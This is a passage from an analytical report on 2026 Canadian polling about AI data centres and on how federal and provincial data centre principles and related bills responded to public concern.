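The national AI strategy needs data centres, which have to be built in particular places. It includes partnerships that could provide 850 megawatts of computing capacity by 2030 and eventually up to 2,300.

In the May poll, 46% said Canada needs domestic AI infrastructure. But 68% would oppose a large data centre within a few blocks of their home, and only 15% would support one. At least 14% of respondents therefore said Canada needs the infrastructure but would oppose a data centre that close to home.

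The institute also asked whether large data centres were good or bad for six things.

| Effect on | Good | Bad | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's ability to compete in AI and technology | 38% | 20% | 42% |
| Businesses and the economy | 29% | 36% | 35% |
| Local governments' tax revenue | 28% | 29% | 42% |
| Job creation | 16% | 52% | 32% |
| Energy and environmental sustainability | 10% | 67% | 24% |
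| Neighbourhoods and surrounding communities | 10% | 63% | 28% |

People mostly saw the benefits as national and the drawbacks as local or environmental. The result on jobs is surprising, because building and running a data centre creates some work. Many respondents were probably thinking of the jobs AI might replace rather than the jobs at the site.

Opposition was similar in cities (67%) and rural areas (73%), and lowest in Quebec (61%). Men aged 55 and over were the most supportive group, at 26%, compared with 5% of women of that age. In its headline, the institute says people would oppose a centre "where they live", which is broader than the question it asked. Someone who objects to a centre two blocks away might accept one in an industrial area on the other side of town.

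The Government of Canada (2026) announced on 11 May, the last day of the poll, that it was advancing plans with the telecommunications company Telus for large-scale data centres. The poll therefore probably measured general unease more than a reaction to the announcement. Hundreds of people marched against proposed centres in Vancouver that month, citing effects on the environment and neighbourhoods. The march is evidence of how strongly some opponents feel, which the poll does not measure well.

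Governments responded over the summer by setting conditions for building data centres. In August, the Government of Ontario (2026) set out a policy that requires data centres to pay the full cost of their electricity and offers only non-financial support to attract them. Two weeks later, Saskatchewan published a framework whose principles include Canadian ownership.

On 3 September, Solomon announced federal principles for data centres. According to BetaKit's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and others sign Canada’s new data centre framework*, the principles are that companies should bring lasting local benefits, avoid shifting electricity costs to the public, limit water use and environmental damage, be open about local effects, and provide strategic value to Canada. The 23 signatories include Google, Microsoft, Meta and Telus. Companies had little reason to refuse, because the principles are voluntary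 and have no binding definitions or penalties.

Solomon said the public had "good questions" and hoped the principles would increase trust. The Logic also quotes him as saying that a community should not see a major facility go up next door and "receive nothing lasting in return". Google's *Supporting Canada's Responsible Data Centre Development Principles* (2026) calls data centres vital infrastructure and accepts that host communities should have meaningful involvement. Anthropic, another signatory, has hired managers to coordinate charitable giving and local investment in places where it hopes to build.

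Environmental groups want binding rules. *Statement from Stephen Legault*, from the group Environmental Defence, welcomed the principles as a starting point but called for regulation to close the loopholes. Legault said the 30 data centres proposed in Alberta could double the province's electricity demand if companies built them all. *Federal data centre framework sets right direction* (2026), from the Pembina Institute, a clean-energy think tank, emphasizes that success depends on the provinces. Solomon similarly said that provincial regulators could write rules with "more legislative teeth".

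The choice of voluntary principles is hard to reconcile with the government's own case for C-34. The Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act* argues that voluntary action by digital services has not kept pace with online harms. Provincial control over electricity explains part of the difference, but the federal government could still have attached binding conditions to the projects it supports.

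### Whether the polls changed any decision

There is no direct evidence that a poll changed any of these decisions, and in some cases the timing rules it out. A draft of the strategy leaked before the institute published its May results, and the government introduced both bills before the July survey came out.

Earlier polls did influence how the government explained its plans. The strategy cites KPMG's study on trust, and figures showing that Canadians are about evenly split on whether AI is good for society and that half see it as a threat to humanity. But officials might have chosen the same policies without these polls. The government had also received more than 11,000 submissions in its own consultation (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026).

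The government says in its explanation of C-34 that Canadians increasingly expect stronger oversight of online services. But specific tragedies probably influenced the bill more than general opinion about AI did. MediaPolicy.ca links the bill to the death of Amanda Todd, a teenager who killed herself after online abuse, and to a mass killing in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, which Miller mentioned in his testimony.

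The case that public opinion had an effect is strongest for data centres. Global News' *Ottawa lays out plan for AI data centres as community backlash grows* reports that Solomon presented the federal principles as an answer to concerns about noise, electricity and water. Respondents had named similar harms in May. But protesters had raised such concerns too, and provinces had their own reasons to worry about electricity supply, so it is impossible to isolate the poll's influence.

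The federal government has kept its plans for rapid AI adoption and has acted mainly where reassuring the public also helps AI spread. If polls strongly shaped federal policy, the government would probably be more cautious about using AI itself and would at least consider taxing companies that replace workers with AI.
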